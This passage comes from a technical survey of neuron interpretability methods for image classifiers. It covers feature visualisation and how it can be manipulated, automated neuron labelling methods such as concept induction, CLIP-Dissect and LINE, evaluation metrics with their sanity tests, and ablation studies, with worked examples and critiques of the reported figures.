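If k is 100, D is 2 and F is 7, then for a photograph B is 0 and C is 7, so the new neuron A behaves like the feather neuron. For a generated image, B is 2 and C is 0, so A behaves like the doughnut neuron. The gradient also passes only through B, so the optimisation produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every output neuron in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

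The second method needs no classifier, because generated images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added extra filters to a convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, with biases so negative that the filters stayed at zero for all training images. Generated images exceeded this threshold, so the extra filters became active and steered the optimisation towards nearly the same picture for all 512 neurons in the layer. The network's accuracy did not change.

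Both methods require access to the network, so they matter most to an auditor examining a network that someone else supplied. Photographs do not offer complete protection, since Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that people can also manipulate which natural images activate a neuron most.

### A test on an ordinary network

Nobody had tampered with the GoogLeNet in their next experiment. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each output neuron, whose correct meaning is known because it is a class. They then compared the activations this image produced in every earlier layer with those of photographs. If r is the rank correlation between two sets of activations, the score for a layer is

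(r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_generated compares the generated image with photographs of its class, r_same compares photographs of the same class, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if a generated cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

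The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A generated image is supposed to leave out the sofa, the lighting and anything else that cat photographs happen to share, so some loss of similarity is a sign that the method works. Differences in early layers, which respond to colours and simple textures, are also harmless, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. The low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem, because if ears and paws activate the output neuron, a good image of them should activate the same intermediate neurons as real ears and paws. However, the test covers only output neurons in one network. An image generated for a middle-layer neuron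 passes through fewer layers before reaching it, so the results may differ.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

In the theoretical part of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask what anyone could infer from perfect visualisations. Suppose we know which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and both values. We can then guess that any other image's activation is at the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even correctly determine in every case whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

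The same holds for much simpler functions. One example is a function of two pixels, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose weights are positive and add up to 1. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the minimum is always 0, when both pixels are black, and the maximum is always 1, when both are white. An image with only the first pixel white gives w₁, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Among the functions in the paper, only constant ones and straight lines with a single input can be predicted reliably. If a function is known to change slowly enough, it is also possible to tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

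These are worst-case results, and trained neurons need not be the worst case. Generated images did help people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. The theorem also applies to photographs, because the most activating photograph is an approximate maximum over a smaller set of images. The theorem shows that a picture of the maximum is not sufficient evidence of how the neuron behaves elsewhere, and the drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile shows that this is a problem in practice.

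### Sampling images instead of maximising

Geirhos and colleagues still suggest using the method to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. *Feature Visualization* concedes, in a passage they quote, that the method will "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" on its own.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and give up the search for a maximum. In their view, an explanation should be a collection of images that activate the neuron well on average but otherwise stay as close as possible to natural ones. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, the collection with the required average activation that departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has the probabilities

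q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the ten images from the section on thresholds, with equal p and β = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 43 per cent to image 10, 24 per cent to image 9 and 10 per cent to image 8. The average activation is about 4.3. This collection therefore includes the cat in image 8, which a top-20-per-cent rule would leave out.

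Zhou and colleagues generate new images instead of reweighting old ones. They use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, and steer each step towards higher activation. They object to ordinary feature visualisation because it can produce images outside the natural range, and to collections of top photographs because a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they compared their collection with one selected by a simple cut-off at the same average score. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), their collection's distance from the original distribution was 0.51, and the cut-off collection's was 0.62.

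Part of this advantage is true by definition, because the formula gives the closest collection with the required average. A different test of faithfulness, such as requiring every image to activate the neuron, would favour the cut-off. Like other learned generators, the diffusion model can also add realistic details to which the neuron doesn't respond. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on features that a second model had extracted from the activations of DINOv3, a recent vision model, so single channels of a convolutional network would need separate experiments.

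### What photographs cannot show

Photographs rarely contain only one feature. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would show birds, and so also beaks, claws and blue sky. If a generated image with a feathery texture but no bird activates the neuron more than any photograph does, the neuron can be strongly active without a beak or the outline of a bird. This conclusion comes from running the image through the network, so it doesn't depend on how well people interpret such pictures. A generated image can also reveal a pattern that is missing from the probing dataset or from the list of concepts.

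The generated image doesn't show that feathers are necessary, because the neuron might respond just as strongly to pine needles. It also doesn't show how the neuron responds to an ordinary photograph of a bird, where the feathers may be small or blurred. A researcher who suspects that the neuron detects feathers would need to test it on photographs of feather boas, pine branches, and birds with their plumage covered.

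## Describing a neuron in words without pixel labels

Feature visualisation can generate an image with a feathery texture, but it doesn't supply the word "feathers". Network dissection can, but only if somebody has outlined feathers in the probing dataset. Two groups of methods describe neurons in words without such outlines. Symbolic methods start from a list of the objects in each image and find which objects distinguish the images that strongly activate the neuron. Multimodal methods use models trained on both images and text to estimate how well a phrase fits an unlabelled picture.

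### Concept induction

Concept induction comes from research on ontologies, which are formal hierarchies of classes in which, for example, cars fall under vehicles. A program takes an ontology and sets of positive and negative examples, and searches for an expression that is true of all the positives and none of the negatives. A tutorial by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to cars, trucks and motorcycles but not to bicycles or pedestrians. The program might return "motor vehicle", a class that includes all three.

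In their 2023 study of 64 neurons in a dense layer, Dalal and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. For each neuron, they formed a positive and a negative set of images, using the cut-offs of 80 and 20 per cent from the section on thresholds.
2. They took the list of objects annotated in each image, ignoring their positions, and linked every name to the class with the same spelling in a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia.
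3. A program called ECII proposed expressions and ranked them by coverage, the share of images in the two sets that an expression classifies correctly.
4. They searched Google Images for the best expression and collected up to 200 pictures. They used 80 per cent of these to check the label and kept the rest for a statistical test.

In symbols, the coverage of an expression E is

coverage(E) = (positives for which E is true + negatives for which E is false) / (all positives and negatives)

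"Crosswalk" had a coverage of 0.994 for neuron 1. High coverage can be misleading because negative images can dominate the calculation. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, an expression that is true of no image has a coverage of 0.99. This may be why "plank and casserole" scored 0.998 for neuron 58, although only 3.75 per cent of the web images for that label activated the neuron.

### How many labels held up

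Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its web images activated the neuron. Of the 64 neurons, 20 had confirmed labels. Another 14 had no label because they had not been active on any image, so the success rate among labelled neurons was 20 out of 50.

The same 19 neurons would have passed under each of the four other pairs of cut-offs compared in the appendix. But many neurons in that badly trained network were active on nearly all the web images or on almost none, so changing the cut-offs was unlikely to affect which neurons passed.

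The criterion for confirmation uses the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. Neuron 43 shows the problem, as it was active on about 85 per cent of unrelated images. It passed with both "central reservation" and "mountain", the program's third suggestion, and would probably have passed with almost any other label.

The Mann–Whitney U test does take other images into account. It sorts all the images by activation and checks whether those for the neuron's label rank higher than chance would explain. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed at the 5 per cent level. The exception was "building", whose neuron was active on 81 per cent of the images for that label and 73 per cent of the others.

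A label can pass this test even when the difference is small. The published results imply that a random crosswalk picture activated neuron 1 more than a random other picture in almost 90 per cent of pairs. For neuron 18, labelled "slope", the figure was only about 60 per cent, where 50 would be chance, yet both labels count as statistically supported.

A label can also pass or fail because of what the search engine returns for it. For neuron 62, the label "sideboard" failed, at 21 per cent, but "buffet" passed, at 84 per cent. Both words can mean the same piece of furniture, but a web search for "buffet" probably also finds tables of food.

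In a later case study, Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and different images, from the SUN2012 collection of scenes. They confirmed 32 of 64 labels, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. The earlier study confirmed 20 labels, and 19 of those also passed the test. Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 with the earlier 19, but the matching figure is 20, because the 32 includes labels that did not pass the test.

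The method transfers to a second network, but the higher count may partly reflect the choice of scenes. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten classes the network learnt to recognise. Some results are also unstable. Five of the 32 labels fell below the 80 per cent needed for confirmation when Sen Sarma and colleagues tested them on 20 held-out images per label.

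### Matching activations to word scores

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. It turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to a picture and a text that fit together. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, uses these embeddings to label neurons. The probing images need no annotations of any kind, and the user supplies a list of candidate words. The method has four steps:

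1. CLIP computes the similarity between every probing image and every word. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, so that p(t | x) expresses how well word t fits image x compared with the other words.
3. The network under study processes the same images, which gives a column of summary activations for each neuron.
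4. The method compares the neuron's column with the column of each word and returns the word that matches best.

The simplest comparison would be a correlation between the two columns. The default version concentrates on the images that activate the neuron most and gives each word the score

score(t) = (sum over all images x of log(1 + w(x) (p(t | x) − 1))) − λ log p(t)

The weight w(x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly image x belongs among the images that activate the neuron most strongly. An image with weight 0 adds nothing to the score, and one with weight 1 adds log p(t | x). The last term lowers the score of words that fit most images, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

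The ten images from the section on thresholds can illustrate the effect of the weights. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 on dogs and 0.05 on cats, and "animal" a probability of 0.3 on both. The three strongest images show two dogs and a cat. If these three have a weight of 1 and the others 0, the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 for "dog" and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for "animal", so "animal" scores higher. If the weights are instead 1 and 0.9 for the dogs and 0.3 for the cat, the products are about 0.27 for "dog" and 0.09 for "animal", so "dog" scores higher. (Both calculations leave out the correction for common words.) Gradual weights reduce the cat's influence without excluding it.

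Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, criticise CLIP-Dissect for sometimes naming an object instead of a simpler pattern, such as "zebra" for stripes. The matching leads to this error because, if all the strongest images show zebras, both words fit them and the scores don't indicate which part of the zebra matters. Dalal and colleagues also point out that a list of common English words lacks the vocabulary for fields such as medical diagnosis.

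### From word lists to free text

MILAN (2022) collected people's descriptions of neurons and trained a captioning model on them. The model then described new neurons without needing a list of candidates. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) skipped this training. It used an existing model to describe crops of the images that activated a neuron most strongly, a language model to condense these descriptions into candidate labels, and an image generator to produce pictures for testing each candidate.

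MAIA (2024) automated the experiments as well. It gives a multimodal language model tools for finding strongly activating images, generating new ones and editing existing ones. The model selects the next experiment, such as removing an object from a photograph to see whether the activation falls.

### Revising a label in a loop

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It keeps a scoreboard of labels, each scored by the neuron's average activation on five generated images. The scoreboard starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model proposes a new label based on the scoreboard, and an image generator produces the images used to score it. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a general term for the three best labels. The final description is the label with the highest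 score.

For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the winning label for 25 per cent of neurons came from the language model rather than the starting vocabulary.

The table compares methods by AUC, here the probability that an image generated from the label activates the neuron more than a control image does. Each figure is an average over 100 neurons in the last layer before the classifier. INVERT searches labelled images for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest AUC.

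| Network and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

LINE leads the next best method by 0.04 to 0.09 on these networks. The 0.15 improvement in the paper's summary comes from a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. LINE has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for labels with the same image generator that the benchmark uses to test them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed above the others.

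They therefore added a test without generated images. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each label fitted each photograph in a dataset, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. LINE's average correlations for the four networks in the table ranged from 0.036 to 0.081. Describe-and-Dissect did better on both networks trained on Places365, with 0.064 and 0.057 against LINE's 0.051 and 0.036.

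The correlations are too low to support Zaigrajew and colleagues' conclusion that LINE's labels fit the full range of a neuron's activations. Even a correlation of 0.081 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in activation. A label can thus name something that reliably excites the neuron and still predict very little about its response to ordinary photographs.

### Discarding labels that fail

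LINE always returns a label, even for a neuron with no clear preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to exclude such neurons at the start and discard wrong labels at the end. The selection step divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by their median and keeps the neuron if the ratio exceeds 10. A neuron with a median of 0.1 and a 99th percentile of 2 would pass with a ratio of 20, while one with a median of 1 and a 99th percentile of 3 would fail with a ratio of 3.

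For each remaining neuron, the method takes the 20 images that activate it most strongly, crops each to its most active region and groups similar crops. CLIP then selects the two best-fitting concepts for each group from a fixed list. To verify a concept, the method uses an image generator to make several pictures of it and computes the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the probing images do. One neuron in a ResNet-18 received the labels "curly dense coat", with an activation rate of 98 per cent, and "small round beards", with a rate of 26 per cent.

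For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 for CLIP-Dissect, 51.5 for Describe-and-Dissect, 46.1 for MILAN and 45.0 for network dissection. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, it was 84.4 per cent, compared with 56.9 for CLIP-Dissect.

The comparison may not be fair, however. Ji and colleagues first compute the average over all labels, then drop every label below it and average the rest. If five labels had rates of 90, 80, 60, 30 and 20 per cent, this step would raise the average from 56 to 77 per cent without changing any label. They do not say whether they filtered the other methods' labels in the same way. Without verification, the new method's rate was 72.9 per cent, which is probably a better figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 57.9. Part of the remaining gap may still come from excluding difficult neurons.

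### Choosing a vocabulary

A fixed vocabulary is best for comparing neurons or networks. If researchers use the same word list for two networks, they can count how many neurons in each have the label "dog". With free text, one neuron might be labelled "puppy" and a similar one "short dense coat", and they would have to decide whether these count as the same label.

Free text is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to include in a list. It needs more computing time, because the method has to generate and test pictures for each proposal. In LINE, image generation takes 88 per cent of the computing time.

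A class hierarchy can supply a general term for a neuron that responds to several related objects, but only if the probing images come with lists of objects. Most of the confirmed labels in both concept induction studies name ordinary objects, such as "skyscraper" and "toilet", so the experiments offer little evidence that the hierarchy produces useful general terms. The language model in LINE can also generalise, for example from strawberries and cherries to "red fruit", but no formal rule ensures that its term covers the examples and excludes everything else.

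### Labels that sound right

Some descriptions are too general to be useful. Zaigrajew and colleagues give "various perched creatures" as a typical description from Describe-and-Dissect, and attribute the problem to cropping, which can leave the describing model with fragments it can't recognise. LINE's scoring tends to favour descriptions that are too specific. If a neuron responds to all dogs but most strongly to huskies, "husky" gets a higher average activation than "dog" and is selected, although "dog" describes the neuron better. A false-alarm test would show that "husky" is too narrow, because many images without huskies would also activate the neuron.

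Labels can also reflect the associations of the models that produce them. If an image generator nearly always draws snowmobiles in snow, its pictures will seem to confirm the label "snowmobile" for a neuron that responds only to snow. Specialised images are another problem. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, the activation rate was 75.5 per cent for the method of Ji and colleagues and 43.2 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, both lower than for the network trained on Places365. The generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views.

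Labels for neurons with no clear function are the most misleading, because readers can't tell from the wording that something is wrong. In the SUN2012 study, concept induction gave neuron 34 the label "little bear, cabinet dresser", with a coverage of 0.96. None of the web images for this label activated the neuron, while 55 per cent of the images for other labels did.

Selecting neurons by activation ratio would probably remove some of these, but it can also remove good ones. If half the images in a probing dataset show sky, a perfect sky detector has a high median activation and fails the test. The ratio measures how rare a neuron's strong responses are, so a low value may only mean the neuron responds to something common.

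## Testing whether an explanation is correct

The labels in the previous section were scored by coverage, activation rate, AUC and correlation, and a label can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. NeuronEval, a framework by Oikarinen and colleagues, puts such scores into a common form so that researchers can test the scoring methods. It covers 19 earlier studies and 18 ways of computing a score.

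### Two lists of numbers and a score

An explanation's score is computed only from two lists of values for n test images. The first list, a₁ to aₙ, gives the neuron's activation on each image. The second, c₁ to cₙ, gives a value between 0 and 1 for how clearly each image shows the concept. Evaluations differ in the formula, the test images, whether each entry stands for an image or a position within an image, and the source of the concept values. These values can come from annotators or from a model such as SigLIP. If the images came from an image generator, the prompt can serve as the label.

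For yes-or-no scores, let N_A be the number of images on which the neuron is active, N_C the number that show the concept, and N_AC the number for which both are true. Then

purity = N_AC / N_A

hit rate = N_AC / N_C

IoU = N_AC / (N_A + N_C − N_AC)

The F1-score equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as the IoU.

The correlation uses the activations as they are:

correlation = (1/n) × sum over all i of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c)

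where ā and c̄ are the means of the two lists, and σ_a and σ_c their standard deviations. The mean activation difference also needs no threshold for the neuron:

mean activation difference = (mean of aᵢ where the concept is present) − (mean of aᵢ where it is absent)

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, suits graded concept values. An image counts as showing the concept if cᵢ is at least τ, and τ moves down through all the values in the list. With P_k and H_k for the purity and hit rate at the k-th value, and P₀ = 0,

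AUPRC = sum over all k of (P_k − P_{k−1}) × H_k

If the concept values are only 0 and 1, this reduces to purity × hit rate + (1 − purity) × N_A/n.

Papers differ on which measure they call "precision" and which they call "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so they call purity "recall" and the hit rate "precision". Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the two words the other way round, although all three also wrote the NeuronEval paper. La Rosa and Gilpin call the hit rate "detection accuracy" and purity "activation coverage". The denominator shows which measure a paper means. It is the number of active images for purity and the number of images with the concept for the hit rate.

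### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron gives 1 for the dogs and the cat and 0 for the rest, so the right label is "pet". The first three columns below are theirs, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Label | Purity | Hit rate | IoU | Correlation | AUPRC | Mean activation difference |
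|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

Purity is perfect for "pet" and "animal", because every active image shows a pet, and every pet is an animal. The hit rate is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. The IoU is 1 only for "pet". The dashes mark scores that can't be calculated for "animal", because they require a comparison with images that don't show an animal, and there are none.

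Most studies with human raters, including the comparison of network dissection with human descriptions, measure purity, because the raters judge only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Raters in such a study would accept "animal" as an explanation of this neuron.

### Missing labels and extra labels

Two sanity tests generalise this example. Both start with a label that fits the neuron well and then make the label worse, which should lower a useful score.

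- In the Missing Labels Test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete a random half of the concept labels, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a pet neuron.
- In the Extra Labels Test, they add labels to random images until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

They ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The simulated concepts range from one found in half of the inputs to one found in 1 out of 10,000. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90 per cent of cases in every version of the tests. The table gives the percentage of cases in which selected scores fell:

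| Score | Missing labels: real, simulated | Extra labels: real, simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 99, 100 | 0, 0 | fails |
| Hit rate | 46, 0 | 100, 100 | fails |
| Accuracy | 24, 60 | 70, 70 | fails |
| AUC (concept against no concept) | 53, 60 | 100, 100 | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 60, 60 | 99, 100 | fails |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88, 100 | 60, 44 | fails |
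| IoU | 94, 100 | 100, 100 | passes |
| Correlation | 99, 100 | 100, 100 | passes |
| AUPRC | 96, 100 | 99, 100 | passes |

The F1-score and cosine similarity also pass, bringing the total to five out of 18. Results are inconclusive for two other scores, including a version of the one CLIP-Dissect uses, and the remaining 11 fail.

Most failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 images out of 10,000 that show a concept. Deleting five of the concept labels halves the IoU, from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and label agree, only falls to 0.9995, because the neuron is inactive and the concept absent in 9,990 of the images. The AUC only falls to 0.99975, because the five active images that lost their label are a tiny fraction of the 9,995 that now count as negative. If 4,000 of the images showed the concept, deleting half the labels would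 clearly lower both scores, accuracy to 0.8 and the AUC to 0.875.

Purity has a different problem because it doesn't count images where the neuron is inactive, however common they are. In the simulated case, all the extra labels are on those images.

Sampling can also make a good score unreliable. Some studies of language models compute the correlation on a sample made up half of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and half of random inputs. If the extra labels cover one input in 1,000, a random half containing 25 inputs has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one of them. The correlation then mostly reflects the strongest inputs, much as purity does.

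Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the sanity tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the score a lot. The researchers therefore also scored many labels for neurons with a known function and measured how reliably each score ranked the correct labels above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the mean activation difference and 0.67 for purity. The hit rate reached 0.80, close to IoU, so this comparison separates the scores less sharply than the sanity tests do. Most of the neurons were in output layers, and neurons in middle layers may behave differently.

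### Testing a label on generated images

A free-text label such as "weightlifting" may have no annotated photographs. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate them instead:

1. An image generator makes pictures from the label, usually 50.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the mean of the neuron's activation map serves as the summary activation.
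3. The scores are the AUC, as in the previous section, and the mean activation difference divided by the standard deviation of the control activations, which makes neurons with different scales comparable.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. Generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

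They then compared labels for 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of several networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. This score favours INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than INVERT on the mean activation difference. MILAN scored poorly partly because it gave labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. All methods tended to score lower in earlier layers.

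It is easy to tell a correct label from a random one, but CoSy's two scores both fail the Missing Labels Test, which involves the harder task of telling "dog" from "husky". Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and 5 per cent of the control photographs show dogs. Generated images of huskies activate the neuron more strongly than the other 95 per cent and tie with the dogs, which gives an AUC of 0.975 if ties count half. Generated images of dogs of all breeds get the same score.

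Oikarinen and colleagues explain that a better formula alone would not help, because the control photographs are treated as lacking the concept simply because nobody generated them from the label, and some of them show it. Those that do would wrongly lower the correct label's IoU but barely change its AUC or mean activation difference. One remedy is to measure the hit rate on generated pictures and purity on real photographs, and combine the two into an F1-score. Another is to have a model estimate the concept values for every image.

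CoSy is still used, and Zaigrajew and colleagues took their AUC figures for LINE from it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports both an AUC on generated images and a correlation between activations and graded concept values, which is a safer combination.

### Asking people about more than the strongest images

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge images from the whole activation range and computed the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activations. Judging every image is expensive. With 50,000 photographs, three raters for each and 0.4 cents per judgement, testing a single label would cost $600. A small random sample doesn't solve this, because it may contain no images with the concept.

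They therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and corrects for this by giving them less weight. The chance of picking an image grows with the product of two distances, which are how far the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept each are from their average. An image with 20 times the usual chance of being picked counts a twentieth as much. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the judgements.

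Raters also make mistakes, in about 13 per cent of judgements. If 100 of 10,000 images show a concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others. The study combines judgements with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how likely the concept was beforehand. If that likelihood is 1 per cent and two raters both say yes, the probability becomes

(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 0.31

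A majority vote would have recorded a definite yes. If SigLIP's estimate gives a prior probability of 50 per cent instead, the same two answers give a probability of 98 per cent. Using SigLIP in this way cut the cost by a further factor of about five.

With 90 images and two raters for each, a label cost 72 cents. The main study compared five methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks, one of them a ResNet-50. These are the average correlations for the ResNet-50, with the two kinds of prior:

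| Method | Same prior for all images | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, limited to one concept | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Linear explanations came first in both columns. A plausible reason, given in the study, is that they are the only ones fitted to the full range of activations, while the methods based on language models rely mainly on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and produce labels that are too specific.

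The size of the lead is less certain. The winning method takes its concept values from SigLIP, which also supplies the prior in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the lead over Describe-and-Dissect is 0.02, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. Unless they needed a special dataset, the methods produced their labels from the ImageNet validation photographs, and the raters judged photographs from the same set. This breaks the NeuronEval paper's rule that test images should be separate, and may help methods that fit the data closely.

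None of the five methods did well in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations, though rater errors probably lower the figure somewhat.

### How far a measured score can be off

Even with perfect labels, a score from a limited number of images may differ from the score on all images of the same kind. Searching a long list makes this worse, because the winner may owe its place to luck. Yan and colleagues adapt a standard result from learning theory to limit the error. If r(δ) is a margin that the error for one concept exceeds with probability at most δ, then for a list of |C| concepts

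|measured score − true score| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept at once

with probability at least 1 − δ. The concept with the highest measured score is then at most 2r(δ/|C|) worse than the best one in the list.

For accuracy on n images, r(δ) is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40,000) / 20,000), or about 0.023. For the IoU, n counts only the images on which the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 200 such images, the margin is 0.16, and the chosen label's IoU could be 0.33 below that of the best label. Many published IoUs are themselves below 0.33, though most are computed over pixels, which are far more numerous than images but not independent of one another.

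The margin depends much less on the length of the list than on the number of images. With the 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts that Mu and Andreas could search, it would be only 1.6 times as large as with 1,000 concepts.

In simulations with a concept found in one out of 1,000 images, the AUC and the hit rate had much larger errors than purity and the IoU. Accuracy had the smallest errors, but it is unhelpful because it fails both sanity tests.

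The guarantee requires a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently at random from the kind of images the claim is about. Images from a web search for "crosswalk" don't meet the sampling requirement. The guarantee also takes the concept values as given, and it covers only how the chosen label compares with others in the list, all of which may be poor.

### Whether the label survives a change of images

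Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how stable a neuron's label is. They draw 100 new datasets from the probing dataset, each of the original size and sampled with replacement, and run the labelling method on each. If the method returns "dog" in 60 runs, "wolf" in 25, "fur" in 11 and other labels in 4, the neuron is assigned "dog, wolf, fur", the smallest set that covers at least 95 runs. For a ResNet-50, network dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

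They also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The bound assumes that this concept is in the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by a fixed amount. Near-synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" would break the second assumption.

The bound is doubtful. In the published formula it falls as the set covers more runs and reaches zero when the set covers all of them, the reverse of what one would expect. The proof also treats the runs as independent repetitions, although they all reuse the same images. If every dog in the probing dataset sits on grass, "grass" may be the top label in all 100 runs. The bootstrap is still useful for finding labels that depend on a handful of images, and it takes little compute, but a label that stays the same across runs can still be wrong.

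### Removing a neuron tests a different claim

All the scores so far test input-based explanations. The usual test of an output-based explanation is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero on every image and measuring the network's accuracy again.

Overall accuracy is usually too coarse to test an explanation of a single neuron. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes one neuron whose removal lowered a scene classifier's accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but affected some of the 365 classes more than others.

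Bau and colleagues therefore measured each class separately in their 2020 experiments with a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For "ski resort", they asked the network to distinguish ski resorts from all other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50 per cent. They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. The ranking used training images, and the results come from separate validation images:

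| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's ability to recognise ski resorts thus depends almost entirely on 20 neurons, which matter little for most other classes. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern across classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

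Bau and colleagues identified the four neurons whose removal most damaged the network's recognition of ski resorts. These neurons had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The match makes the labels more believable, but measuring the damage from removing a neuron doesn't test what activates it.

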